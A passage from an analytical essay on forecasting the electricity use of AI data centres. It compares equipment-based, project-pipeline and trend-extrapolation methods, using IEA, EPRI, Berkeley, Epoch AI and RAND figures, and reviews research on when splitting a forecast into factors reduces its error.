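A draw of about 9.4 GW uses 82 TWh over a year. Counting only Nvidia and AMD gives 5.3 GW and 46 TWh. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025, so de Vries-Gao estimated that all AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of that year. If the new servers had arrived evenly through the year, the average would have been about 16 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. This only roughly matches the IEA-based figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, because that figure also covers storage and other equipment at those sites.

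Google doesn't publish the size or power of its own chips, so the method relies on analogy for the 43 per cent of packaging capacity that went to companies other than Nvidia and AMD. The result depends most on utilisation and PUE, which can't be derived from the packaging data.

### Supply limits and the IEA's cases

The IEA's model also uses server shipments, with projections from the research firm Omdia. In the Base Case, the central projection, Spencer and colleagues project that accelerator shipments will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when companies would add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year. AI-focused sites would use 465 TWh in 2030, about three times their 2025 level, out of 950 TWh for all data centres.

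Electricity use grows faster than shipments here because servers accumulate. Few of the servers running in 2025 were more than two or three years old, since the boom had just begun, but by 2030 five years of much larger shipments will be running together. Forecasters who apply the growth rate of chip sales directly to electricity will therefore underestimate electricity use early in a boom and overestimate it later, when sales level off and retirements catch up.

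The IEA surrounds the Base Case with three others:

- The Lift-Off Case has faster adoption of AI, and manufacturers and grid operators clear the bottlenecks.
- The Headwinds Case has slower adoption, weaker returns on investment and local delays.
- The High Efficiency Case keeps the Base Case's demand for AI but meets it with smaller models, better software and some processing on users' own devices.

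In the 2025 edition's Lift-Off Case, data centre electricity use roughly triples by 2030. Spencer and colleagues now expect the Lift-Off Case to stay closer to the Base Case in the near term, because factories can't supply enough equipment for much faster growth.

Memory is currently the tightest limit. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is broadly the rate in the Base Case. New factories will probably not end the shortage before the end of 2027.

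Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Spencer and colleagues give two to three years for a transformer, about five for a gas turbine, and five to ten for a grid connection in many places. A war in the Middle East has also cut supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and cannot adequately replace. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the conflict.

These limits are the main reason to trust equipment-based forecasts for the next two years. They are also why the IEA left its 2030 figure almost unchanged, although spending on data centres had jumped. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about 75 per cent more in 2026, but part of the increase covers higher prices.

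The Berkeley and IEA forecasts use similar methods but are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues put US data centre electricity use at about 234 TWh in 2025 and 649 TWh in 2030. Subtracting those figures from the IEA's world totals leaves 251 TWh for the rest of the world in 2025 and 301 TWh in 2030. Demand there would then grow by less than 4 per cent a year, even though the European Union's planned projects amount to 2.3 times its existing capacity and India, Malaysia and the Gulf states are planning large sites.

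The US figure is probably too high or the world figure too low. One likely cause is that the reference case assigns the world's entire supply of custom AI chips to the US. These chips made up 27 per cent of accelerators in 2024, and the data supplier uses the global total as its US forecast because nobody publishes where the chips go. Smith and colleagues also compare their result with the IEA's 2025 projection for the US, about 430 TWh in 2030, and attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. The two teams use nearly the same equations, but their results differ by half, almost entirely because of the shipment assumptions.

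### Project pipelines and connection queues

Some forecasters count buildings instead of servers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body for the power industry, lists data centres that are operating, under construction or planned in each state. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, turn that list into three scenarios by varying the share of projects that companies finish by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) give the shares:

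| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

*AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) reports a range of 383 to 793 TWh. This is about 60 per cent higher than the range EPRI published in 2024, mainly because companies announced many new projects in between.

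EPRI's percentages and Berkeley's aren't directly comparable. EPRI's high scenario has lower electricity use than Berkeley's highest (793 against 843 TWh) but a larger share of the national total (17 against 15.3 per cent). Berkeley's share is smaller because Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast in which other uses of electricity also grow quickly, by 24 per cent between 2024 and 2030.

The pipeline method's main advantage is that it shows where demand will be. Shipment data show how many chips reach the US but not which substations they will need, whereas each planned project has a location. EPRI can therefore estimate that data centres, which already use over a quarter of Virginia's electricity, will use 41 to 59 per cent of it by 2030. That figure is much more useful to a utility for planning than a national total.

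The weakness of forecasting from announced capacity is the completion rate. EPRI treats announced capacity as an indicator of the pipeline, not a forecast of peak demand, because new sites fill up over several years and usually peak well below their stated maximum. Mytton calls an announcement "a claim on power", land, equipment and political permission, and regards EPRI's work as a map of where developers want the grid to expand. Projects also fail for reasons unrelated to chips, such as local opposition, which blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

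Requests for grid connections can far exceed anything that companies could build, as they do in Texas. In December 2024, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests from large users for 63 GW of connections. The total was over 230 GW by January 2026 and over 438 GW by the middle of that year, when data centres accounted for nearly 90 per cent of it (ERCOT, 2026). The grid's record demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

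Smith and colleagues calculate that using 649 TWh in a year would require about 148 GW of grid connections across the US, if sites use half of their connection on average. Data centre requests in Texas alone total more than two and a half times that capacity, but the world's memory supply supports only about 25 GW of AI servers a year.

Requesting a grid connection costs much less than building a data centre. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used to study projects one at a time, and each large new project could invalidate the studies of those ahead of it. It has now designed a process that studies projects in batches. Developers in the first batch must post financial security and prove that they control their sites, with a deadline planned for June 2027.

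In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, then estimated at 474 GW, and ERCOT delayed the first batch (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause on data centers*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials said the pause could affect its next long-term demand forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The queue will become a better predictor once developers have to put down money, but a forecaster in 2026 can't yet know how much of it will remain.

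### Utilisation, and the years after the order book

Researchers know more about how many servers there are than about how heavily they are used. Smith and colleagues cut their assumed inference utilisation from 40 to 20 per cent after several industry experts told them the original figure was too high, but they had no measurements to confirm either figure. De Vries-Gao assumed a draw of 65 per cent of rated power for all AI work, citing a range of 60 to 70 per cent. In the worked example above, the average server draws about 39 per cent of its rated power.

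The difference matters even when supply is certain. If manufacturers shipped AI servers with a total rated power of exactly 25 GW in a year, those servers would add about 97 TWh to annual electricity use on the worked example's assumptions, or 171 TWh with de Vries-Gao's utilisation and PUE. Operators know the true values for their own fleets, and publishing them would narrow these forecasts more than better shipment data would.

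Agents may also shift some work from accelerators to other machines. Mytton argues that software that plans, searches and checks its own results relies heavily on ordinary processors, storage and databases, so forecasters can't count only accelerators. The Berkeley model includes conventional servers, but it assumes the same number of them in every scenario, however much AI work there is.

The method's larger weakness is that its equation has no term for demand. Forecasters can count output and ignore demand while factories sell everything they can make, but once new memory plants open and grid connections arrive, shipments will depend on how much AI people want to buy. Spencer and colleagues therefore see uncertainty widening after 2030, with a possibility of much higher demand. Smith and colleagues leave out technological breakthroughs, changes in regulation and shortages of grid power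 because they could only guess at them.

Orders for accelerators extend six months to two years ahead, and much of the forecast for 2030 falls beyond that period. For later years, analysts divide the amount they expect buyers to spend by an expected price per chip. Because nobody has designed those chips yet, analysts count them as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a current model, on the reasoning that power use grows with the area of silicon. Successive editions of these forecasts have cut the number of accelerators expected in 2030 by as much as half, while the expected spending has risen. For servers as a whole, the market data end in 2029, and Smith and colleagues get the 2030 figure by extending the growth rates of the preceding years.

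## Forecasts that extend the trend of the total

Server orders extend only a year or two ahead, and after that equipment-based forecasts rely on recent growth rates. Other forecasters apply growth rates to the total from the start.

Totals are often steadier than their parts because surprises in different factors partly cancel out, and because servers stay in use for years, so one year's changes affect only some of them. While the energy used by Google's median prompt was falling 33-fold, people took up video generators and software agents, which the IEA says can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a chat answer. A forecaster working from energy per query had to predict both changes. Electricity use by all data centres still grew 17 per cent in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection.

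The compute used to train the largest models has also grown steadily. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper with Epoch AI, estimates that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. Over that period, language models replaced image recognition systems as the largest models, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the compute used for similar American ones. Every large American cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment.

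A forecaster who works from factors has to estimate how much more companies build when each unit of compute does more. Extending the trend of the total avoids that estimate, because the total's past growth reflects how companies have responded. It also needs only one data series and one assumption, that the trend will continue, so the calculation is easy to repeat.

### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage traces a curve that gets steeper every year, but its logarithm follows a straight line. Analysts therefore take the natural logarithm of each value and fit a line by least squares, which minimises the squared distances between the line and the points:

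ln(total) = a + b × years

The total multiplies by e^b each year, and it doubles every ln 2 ÷ b years.

Epoch AI applied this method to the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre on record. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and nine sites or expansions set it during that period. Fitting a line to those nine points gives b = 1.185, which means the record grew about 3.3-fold a year (e^1.185) and doubled about every seven months.

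The forecast also needs an interval. For a straight-line fit, the interval extends above and below the line, in logarithms, by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (T − m)² ÷ S)

Here s is the typical scatter of the points around the line (0.12 in this case), n is the number of points, T is the forecast date, m is the average date of the data, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the dates and m. The multiplier t sets the confidence level and is about 1.9 for a 90 per cent interval with nine points. The last term under the root widens the interval as the horizon grows, because an error in the slope shifts the forecast more the further the line is extended.

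The trend line gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents (interval 1.1 to 2.0 million) for early December 2026 and 5.2 million (interval 3.5 to 7.6 million) for January 2028.

These intervals are too narrow because they measure scatter around the line and assume that the line stays straight. Epoch AI also tracks sites under construction, and it expects no site to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, until the second half of 2027. By the end of September 2027, the line reaches 3.8 million, and the bottom of its interval is 2.7 million. The record would therefore stay below the 90% interval for most of 2027. Epoch AI expects a return to the trend around the end of 2027, when two very large sites in Iowa and Louisiana are due to open.

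### Choosing the series, the window and the end date

The arithmetic is simple, but the analyst first has to make several choices, and these can change the forecast more than the scatter in the data does.

Forecasters must choose which series to extend. Campos and Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The difference comes from computing capacity per watt, which has improved about 1.4-fold a year. An analyst forecasting electricity should extend the power trend, since converting compute into power needs a separate forecast of efficiency.

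The growth rate of compute depends on how it is measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

The period used for the fit matters just as much. Epoch AI earlier fitted a trend to the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, starting from 2022, and got growth of 3.3-fold a year (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1). In October 2026 Juniewicz and You fitted the series from 2024 and got about 2.5-fold, below the earlier interval. The difference comes from 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. Over five years, the earlier rate would multiply quarterly sales by about 390 and the later one by about 98.

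Starting the trend in 2024 excludes a surge that is unlikely to recur, but it relies on fewer data points, and the last few may be unusual. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, go on sale.

The end date of a trend forecast depends on how long the forecaster trusts the trend to continue. Epoch AI ends its projection for the largest data centres in April 2028, so that the forecast covers about as long a period as the data. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but most users of energy forecasts want figures for 2030 or later.

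### Current trends in AI compute and power

The table gives the main trends Epoch AI has published, including the training power trend from its joint paper with EPRI. The doubling times follow from the growth rates.

| Series | Window | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2018 to 2025 | 2.2-fold | 10 to 11 months |
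| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of all Nvidia AI chips | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train language models has grown four- to sixfold a year (90 per cent interval). Power has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient and longer training runs have spread the same energy over more days.

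EPRI extends the training power trend from a base of about 100 megawatts in early 2025. At 2.2-fold growth a year, the largest training run would draw about 5 GW after five years. For all AI data centres worldwide, EPRI starts from 10 GW in 2025. It divides the 2.3-fold annual growth of Nvidia's installed compute by 1.4 for chip efficiency, which gives growth of 64 per cent a year and about 120 GW in 2030. Half of that would be in the United States. Eleven months later, Ostrovsky estimated that American AI data centres would reach up to 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

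### RAND's projection

The highest well-known figures come from the research organisation RAND. Its newsletter item *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) summarises a study by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, which estimates that AI data centres could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. These projections are conditional on the supply of AI chips continuing to grow exponentially.

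A short calculation roughly reproduces RAND's forecasts. EPRI's paper gives RAND's estimate of capacity at the start of 2025 as 10.7 GW and the growth rate it used as 70 per cent a year. Adding 10 GW in 2025, and then 70 per cent more each year than the year before, gives 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030. EPRI applied the same 70 per cent to the installed total, starting from 10 GW in 2025, and got 140 GW for 2030. RAND's path ends more than twice as high partly because it nearly doubles capacity in the first year and includes six years of construction, whereas EPRI's has five years of growth.

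RAND's path looks plausible at first but later exceeds supply limits. It implies about 29 GW of new capacity in 2027, slightly more than the 25 GW of AI servers a year that memory factories can support, and about 140 GW in 2030. If AI data centres drew 70 per cent of their capacity on average, as EPRI assumes, RAND's 327 GW would use 2,000 TWh a year, over four times the IEA's central projection for AI-focused sites.

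Trend forecasts can also turn out too low. RAND projected that training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, already has about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI, though one training run may not use the whole site.

### When money, chips or power might bend the lines

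Forecasters do not expect these rates to last, since power demand that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. EPRI expects growth in training compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s" and treats the timing as the main uncertainty. Its paper cites a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that fourfold annual growth was feasible through 2030 but that limits on chips, power and data could constrain it soon afterwards.

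Money may limit growth sooner. The cost of training the largest models has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and xAI's first cluster in Memphis cost an estimated $7 billion. At that rate, a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Epoch AI has argued that investors will prefer to fund growth in steps of about tenfold, checking the returns from each step before funding the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so growth should slow gradually.

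The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether financing will limit data centre construction. In June, Juniewicz calculated that the capital spending of five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The IEA concludes that companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own balance sheets alone, which makes construction sensitive to investor sentiment. In August, Hutcheson, also writing for Epoch AI, used Anthropic's construction plans to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

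Ostrovsky expects that American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand, because power costs little compared with chips and operators who can afford the chips will pay for the power. If trends continue, the largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. Ostrovsky thinks companies would then link several sites.

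### Three extrapolations for 2030

In the IEA's data, the growth rate of total electricity use depends heavily on the series and window chosen. The IEA reported in 2025 that data centre use had been growing by about 12 per cent a year up to 2024. The table compares that rate with the faster ones for 2025.

| Series | Starting point | Growth per year | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, earlier rate | 415 TWh in 2024 | 12% | 820 TWh |
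| All data centres, latest rate | 485 TWh in 2025 | 17% | 1,060 TWh |
| AI-focused sites only | 155 TWh in 2025 | 50% | 1,180 TWh |

The last two rows can't both be right, because AI-focused sites can't use more electricity than all data centres. At least one of the growth rates has to change before 2030.

The contradiction arises because the growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. In 2024 AI-focused sites accounted for about a quarter of data centre electricity and other sites for three-quarters. The next year's growth was therefore 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 6 = 17 per cent. By 2025 the AI-focused share had risen to 32 per cent. If both parts keep their growth rates, the total speeds up every year:

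| Year | AI-focused sites (TWh) | Other sites (TWh) | Total (TWh) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 330 | 485 | 17% |
| 2026 | 233 | 350 | 582 | 20% |
| 2027 | 349 | 371 | 720 | 24% |
| 2028 | 523 | 393 | 916 | 27% |
| 2029 | 785 | 417 | 1,201 | 31% |
| 2030 | 1,177 | 442 | 1,619 | 35% |

In this table, the total's growth rate rises towards 50 per cent even though neither part accelerates, because the fast-growing part makes up more of the total each year. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the total misses this acceleration. An analyst who extends the total at 17 per cent, with other sites still growing at 6 per cent, implicitly assumes that growth at AI-focused sites falls from 50 per cent to an average of 32 per cent.

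The assumption may still be a good one. In the IEA's central projection, AI-focused use grows by only about 25 per cent a year and the total reaches 950 TWh, which is below the 17 per cent line and far below 1,619 TWh. The 50 per cent rate also comes from a single year early in a construction boom, when a few large sites could raise it sharply.

Extending the trend of the fastest-growing part on its own is the riskiest choice. OpenAI's power capacity was about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it tripled every year until the end of 2030, it would reach about 460 GW, more than RAND's projection for all AI data centres worldwide. OpenAI has grown that fast partly because it started small, and its share of the world's AI compute can't rise above 100 per cent.

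### When the causes change

The main objection to trend extrapolation is that trends break when their causes change, and the fitted line contains no information about those causes. Training compute has had at least one very large break. The compute used to train the largest models grew about 1.4-fold a year before the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s, 6.7-fold a year from then until 2018, and 4.2-fold a year after that. Over five years, 1.4-fold growth multiplies compute by about 5 and 6.7-fold growth by about 13,500, so a five-year forecast made just before the break could have fit decades of earlier data very well and still been too low by a factor of about 2,500.

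Extrapolations of data centre electricity use have failed before, and *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) responded to headlines about "explosive" growth by returning to the measured data. The recent trend may also be a poor guide to demand, because during a chip shortage it mostly reflects how fast chip factories expand.

Defenders of extrapolation reply that decompositions assume trends too, and usually more of them. EPRI makes both kinds of forecast for the power of the largest training runs, which allows a direct comparison. Extending past power growth gives 2.2-fold a year. The factor-based forecast divides the growth of training compute by the growth of chip efficiency and of training time:

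power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 33 to 52 per cent a year and training runs lengthen by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Its central estimate is that power grows 2.6-fold a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. After five years, the central forecast for power is 2.3 times as high as a simple extension of the trend in total power.

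Most of that difference comes from EPRI's judgement that training runs, which have been lengthening by 26 to 50 per cent a year, will lengthen more slowly because many already last about 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would make little sense, since a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. The past growth of power does not reflect that limit, so the decomposition does add information here.

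The forecaster still has to guess how companies will respond to the limit. They could build larger clusters to keep compute growing fourfold, which would push up power as the factor-based forecast assumes, or they could accept slower growth in compute, which would make the simple extension more accurate. EPRI presents both forecasts for this reason. According to Epoch AI, the data centres that companies had announced when the paper came out in 2025 were consistent with the lower end of its range, where the simple extension lies.

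## When splitting a forecast into factors reduces its error

EPRI's two forecasts of training power differ because the factor-based one includes a judgement about how long training runs can last. Researchers have been testing since at least the 1970s whether splitting a problem into factors makes the answer more accurate. Most of their tests concern subjects unrelated to AI, such as hotel sales, wheat harvests and road deaths.

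The argument for decomposition has three premises:

1. Forecasters can predict each factor more accurately than they can predict the total.
2. Errors in different factors do not move together, so some of them cancel.
3. The factors have matching boundaries, so they multiply to the total that the forecaster wants.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the first two as conditions for success. The third matters whenever the factors come from different sources, as they usually do in AI forecasts.

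### How the errors combine

Take the error in a factor to be the natural logarithm of its forecast divided by its true value. The factors multiply, so these errors add, and the usual rule for the variance of a sum applies:

variance of the total's error = sum of the factors' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of every pair

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error. The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.5 means about two-thirds of forecasts fall within a factor of 1.65 (e^0.5) of the truth.

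Suppose a forecaster multiplies four factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale. Their variances of 0.25 sum to 1.0. If each of the six pairs of factors has a correlation of 0.3, each covariance is 0.075. Each covariance counts twice in the total variance, so together they add 0.9.

| Correlation of every pair | Variance of total | Standard deviation | Two-thirds of forecasts within a factor of | 90% of forecasts within a factor of |
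|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0 (independent) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.38 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| 1 (errors always move together) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 27 |

In every row, the total is less certain than any one of its factors. Splitting therefore helps only if a direct forecast of the total would have been even worse, so the first premise is more demanding than it looks. With four equally uncertain factors, each factor's standard deviation has to be less than half that of a direct forecast if the errors are independent, and less than 36 per cent of it if the errors have correlations of 0.3.

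The last row also applies when an analyst multiplies four high values to get a high scenario. If each value is one standard deviation too high, the result is 7.4 times too high, an error that would be very unlikely if the four errors were independent. This is why Smith and colleagues call the ends of their range for US data centres a stress test.

The formula covers errors that scatter around the right answer. Errors in the same direction compound. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two factors that are each 20 per cent too high make the total 44 per cent too high. Four such factors would make it 107 per cent too high. An analyst who is too enthusiastic about AI could easily overestimate users, queries per user and compute per query at the same time.

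More data on the factors won't fix an error caused by mismatched boundaries. If a forecaster multiplies an exact count of Google's prompts by the energy per prompt of the active chips alone, the estimate will be too low by a factor of 2.4. The error disappears if the forecaster starts from a measured total and uses the factors only to forecast growth, provided that the mismatch stays constant.

### Trends in the factors add up to the trend in the total

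A forecaster with no special knowledge of the factors might extend each one's past trend and multiply the results. If each trend is a least-squares line fitted to the factor's logarithms over the same years, this gives exactly the same forecast as extending the total's trend in the same way.

The reason is in the formula for the slope of the line:

slope = sum of [(year − average year) × ln(value)] ÷ sum of (year − average year)²

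The slope of each fitted line is a weighted sum of the yearly logarithms, with weights that depend only on the dates. The logarithm of the total is the sum of the factors' logarithms in every year, so the total's slope is the sum of the factors' slopes. The same holds for the lines' starting points. The table shows this for invented data.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Fitted growth per year | Forecast for year 4 |
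|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (millions) | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1.41-fold | 317.5 |
| Electricity per user (kWh) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2-fold | 6.35 |
| Total (GWh) | 100 | 200 | 800 | 2.83-fold | 2,016 |

The number of users stalls in year three while electricity per user jumps, yet multiplying the values from the two factors' trend lines (317.5 × 6.35) gives the same 2,016 GWh as the trend line through the total. Each year, the total's distance from its line is the sum of the factors' distances from theirs, so an interval fitted to the total already reflects any past tendency of the factors' errors to cancel or reinforce each other.

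EPRI's data on training runs come close to this result. Dividing past growth in compute by the midpoints of EPRI's ranges for past growth in chip efficiency and run length gives power growth of about 2.1-fold a year, compared with a measured 2.2-fold.

A decomposition can therefore improve on the total's trend only by using information that the factors' own trends don't contain. For AI, some of this information is quite good, such as the size of the world's population, advance orders for chips and the rated power of servers.

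When one factor departs from its trend, the forecaster has to decide how the others will change. If users stopped growing while work per user kept rising fivefold a year and energy per task kept falling tenfold, as in the IEA-based figures for 2025, electricity use would halve every year. That is implausible while companies keep adding AI servers. More likely, work per user would grow faster or efficiency would improve more slowly, but the forecaster can't tell which, or by how much, from the limit on users.

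Analysts calculate work per user by dividing the total by the other factors, so a trend fitted to it also includes the total's trend. Premise one can't hold for such a factor unless someone measures it separately.

Factor trends and total trends give different forecasts when the analyst fits them over different periods or by different methods. This can easily happen with AI data, because user counts start around 2023 while data on Nvidia's installed compute go back to 2019. The difference then comes from the choice of years and isn't evidence that decomposition adds information.

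The result also doesn't apply to parts that are added rather than multiplied, such as AI-focused sites and other data centres. In that case, extending each part's trend gave a much higher total for 2030 than extending the trend of the sum.

### Experiments with large and familiar numbers

MacGregor and Armstrong studied when splitting an estimate helps people who have no data. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on 10 problems whose answers they took from almanacs. Some participants estimated each quantity directly. Others estimated its components, which the researchers multiplied. For a question about immigration from Argentina, for example, one component was the US population.

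The error ratio is the estimate divided by the truth, or the truth divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A ratio of 1 means the estimate is exact, and a ratio of 10 means it is ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
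| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
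| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the forecast into factors reduced the error for five of the six very large quantities and increased it for three of the four smaller ones. The paper reports a typical gain of about 20-fold for the large quantities, but it subtracts one error ratio from the other to get that figure. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The gains for shoes and trousers were too small to rule out chance.

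The spread of the answers helps explain the results. The middle half of the direct answers on wheat spanned a factor of about 2,000, and splitting the question narrowed that to a factor of eight, because people found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. On Argentine immigration, splitting widened the range from a factor of 10 to about 140. Each part was as uncertain as the total, so multiplying them compounded the errors, as the variance formula predicts.

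Splitting got rid of very large errors but didn't make people's answers precise. Across all ten problems, 10.9 per cent of direct answers and 9.0 per cent of answers reached by splitting fell within 10 per cent of the true value.

The researchers also reanalysed two older experiments and found similar results. In one, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 for six very large quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five familiar ones.

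Splitting a forecast helps partly by replacing a number people can't picture with numbers they can. AI decompositions often do the opposite. Most people have little feel for 10¹⁴ calculations per query or 140 million tokens per workday, but a forecaster can compare a total in terawatt-hours with a country's electricity use. The total from the first version of the workday model exceeded the world's electricity use, and someone guessing it directly would probably have given a much lower number.

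### The 35 per cent average

*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), the best-known summary of the evidence, reviewed research on 28 guidelines for forecasters and found 17 papers on decomposition. In the nine that measured the size of the effect, decomposition reduced error by an average of 35 per cent.

| What the researchers split | How they combined the parts | Error reduction |
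|---|---|---|
| Company earnings | Added | 3% and 17% |
| Pairs of monthly data series | Added | 26% |
| Completion times of projects | Added | 49% |
| US air passengers, by airport | Added | About 50% |
| Sales of petrol stations, by type of station | Grouped | 29% |
| Sales of photographic equipment, into starting level and trend | Trend applied to level | 23% |
| US hotel and lodging sales, into starting level and change | Change applied to level | 29% and 45% |
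| Monthly series, into seasonal factors and the rest | Multiplied | 23% |
| 31 very uncertain quantities | Multiplied | 36%, 50% and 67% |

Only the last row covers multiplying estimates of several unknown factors, as AI forecasters do. It summarises experiments in which people guessed quantities such as the number of items the US Postal Service handled in the previous year. Without that row, the average is about 32 per cent, but it then mostly reflects sums and corrected starting points.

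The selection of problems probably also overstates the method's benefit, because all 31 involved high uncertainty, where splitting should do best. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, report that decomposition improved accuracy in all 16 earlier studies they reviewed, which is surprising given the losses in the 1994 experiment. The review averages the comparisons within each paper, so a paper with both gains and losses can still count in favour of decomposition.

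Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept most of the review's advice but call the evidence on many of its guidelines "slight" and the error reductions "highly uncertain". They tested guidelines on trends and regression rather than decomposition. They found that the best method depended on the data, so an average across many kinds of problem is a weak guide to any one of them.

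The most practical lesson for AI comes from Tessier and Armstrong's own study, the lodging row in the table. The US government's first estimates of annual lodging sales were often poor. For example, it first put 1968 sales at $7.3 billion, then revised the figure to $6.5 billion three years later. Averaging the first estimates with those of a simple economic model cut the error in the starting level from 10.5 to 4.4 per cent, and forecasts that started from the averaged level were more accurate. The study covered only 28 forecasts for one industry. But S&P's and the IEA's estimates of data centre electricity use in 2025 differ by about 60 per cent, so a forecaster may gain more by settling what the present total includes than by refining growth rates.

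### A test on real forecasts

*Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, 2005) provides the evidence closest to AI demand. It covers totals that are subject to opposing forces. Road deaths, for example, equal miles driven times deaths per mile. Miles driven tend to rise while safer cars and roads reduce deaths per mile, so the direction of the total is hard to judge even when the direction of each factor is clear.

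The tests used forecasts one to ten years ahead for 12 annual series on car and airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. Armstrong expected splitting a forecast to help where forecasters understood the forces on each component and could forecast the components fairly accurately. Nine series met these conditions at least partly, and splitting cut their errors by more than half. It made little difference for the other three.

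Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each component over the same years would have given the same forecast as fitting one to the logarithm of their product, so that gain must have come from treating the components differently. The method is designed to use prior knowledge of which way each component is heading.

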